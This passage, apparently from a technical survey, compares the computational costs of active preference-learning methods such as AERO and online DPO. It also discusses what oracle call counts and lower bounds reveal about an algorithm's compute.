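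The 100 networks add little computation because they share one large network that processes each response once. Counting them as separate reward functions would overstate the method's computation by a factor of about 100.

Asghari and colleagues also tried retraining both models from scratch on all the data after every 400 batches of 64 labels. For 200,000 labels, this requires processing about 14,000 batches in total instead of 3,125. Retraining after every batch would raise the total to 4.9 million. Asghari and colleagues call frequent retraining "computationally onerous". Their incremental updates avoid it, but lack the guarantees that Li and colleagues prove for linear rewards.

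In the second experiment, *AERO*, the algorithm asks the labeller about prompts on which an ensemble of 20 reward models disagrees, and lets the ensemble label most of the others. The table gives totals over three training runs of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. COPO adds an exploration bonus to DPO, and SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble.

| Method | Labels | Responses generated | GPU-hours |
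|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 384,000 | about 67 |
| COPO | 192,000 | 576,000 | about 100 |
| SEA | 135,900 | 3,840,000 | about 170 |
| AERO | 81,800 | 3,840,000 | about 160 |

AERO used 57% fewer labels than online DPO but ten times as many responses and 2.4 times as many GPU-hours, so neither the number of labels nor the number of responses predicted computing time well. At equal computing time, online DPO had the higher win rate for about the first 12 GPU-hours of each run, and AERO led after that.

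The 93 extra GPU-hours saved about 110,000 labels. That is about three GPU-seconds per label, or less than a fifth of a cent at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is an excellent trade if people provide the labels. But in the experiment, a reward model with 8 billion parameters provided them, and it could probably score a pair of responses in well under three seconds. With a labeller that fast, saving labels may not be worth the extra computation.

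### What call counts are good for

The best argument for counting calls is that it allows a fair comparison between algorithms that send similar problems to the same oracle. For example, SpannerGreedy calls its action-optimization oracle far less often per round than SpannerIGW does, so it uses less compute on these calls, however much each one takes. This will still be true when solvers or chips get faster, whereas a measurement in GPU-hours goes out of date much sooner.

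A better count can also include some of what the simple one omits. Rohatgi and Foster count each call by the length of its input, so the 10,000 refits total about 50 million units and the 14 refits total 16,383, as they should. This method also captures accuracy, because their regression oracle guarantees a small error only if it receives enough examples. A planning call that needs an error of 9 × 10^(−15) would need an enormous dataset, and the length of that dataset would add to the count. The count still omits the time inside the solver, the time to generate each response and the possibility of running calls in parallel.

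Call counts are most informative in lower bounds. An upper bound of 80 calls doesn't limit total time unless we know how long one call takes. A lower bound on calls implies a minimum amount of work, because every call takes some time. Hazan and Koren's √N lower bound is stronger still, since it covers total time. Such bounds apply only to algorithms that access the problem only through the given oracle, so they may not hold for an algorithm that can also see, for example, the probabilities of responses.

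Parallel hardware can also make a large lower bound practical to meet. Ignoring constants, and with enough features, the sampling lower bound of Foster and colleagues is about 22,000 responses at β = 0.05. Gao and colleagues' runs generated 1,024 responses per step, so they would generate that many in about 22 steps. At β = 0.01 the bound is about 5 × 10²¹ responses, more than any realistic number of machines could generate.
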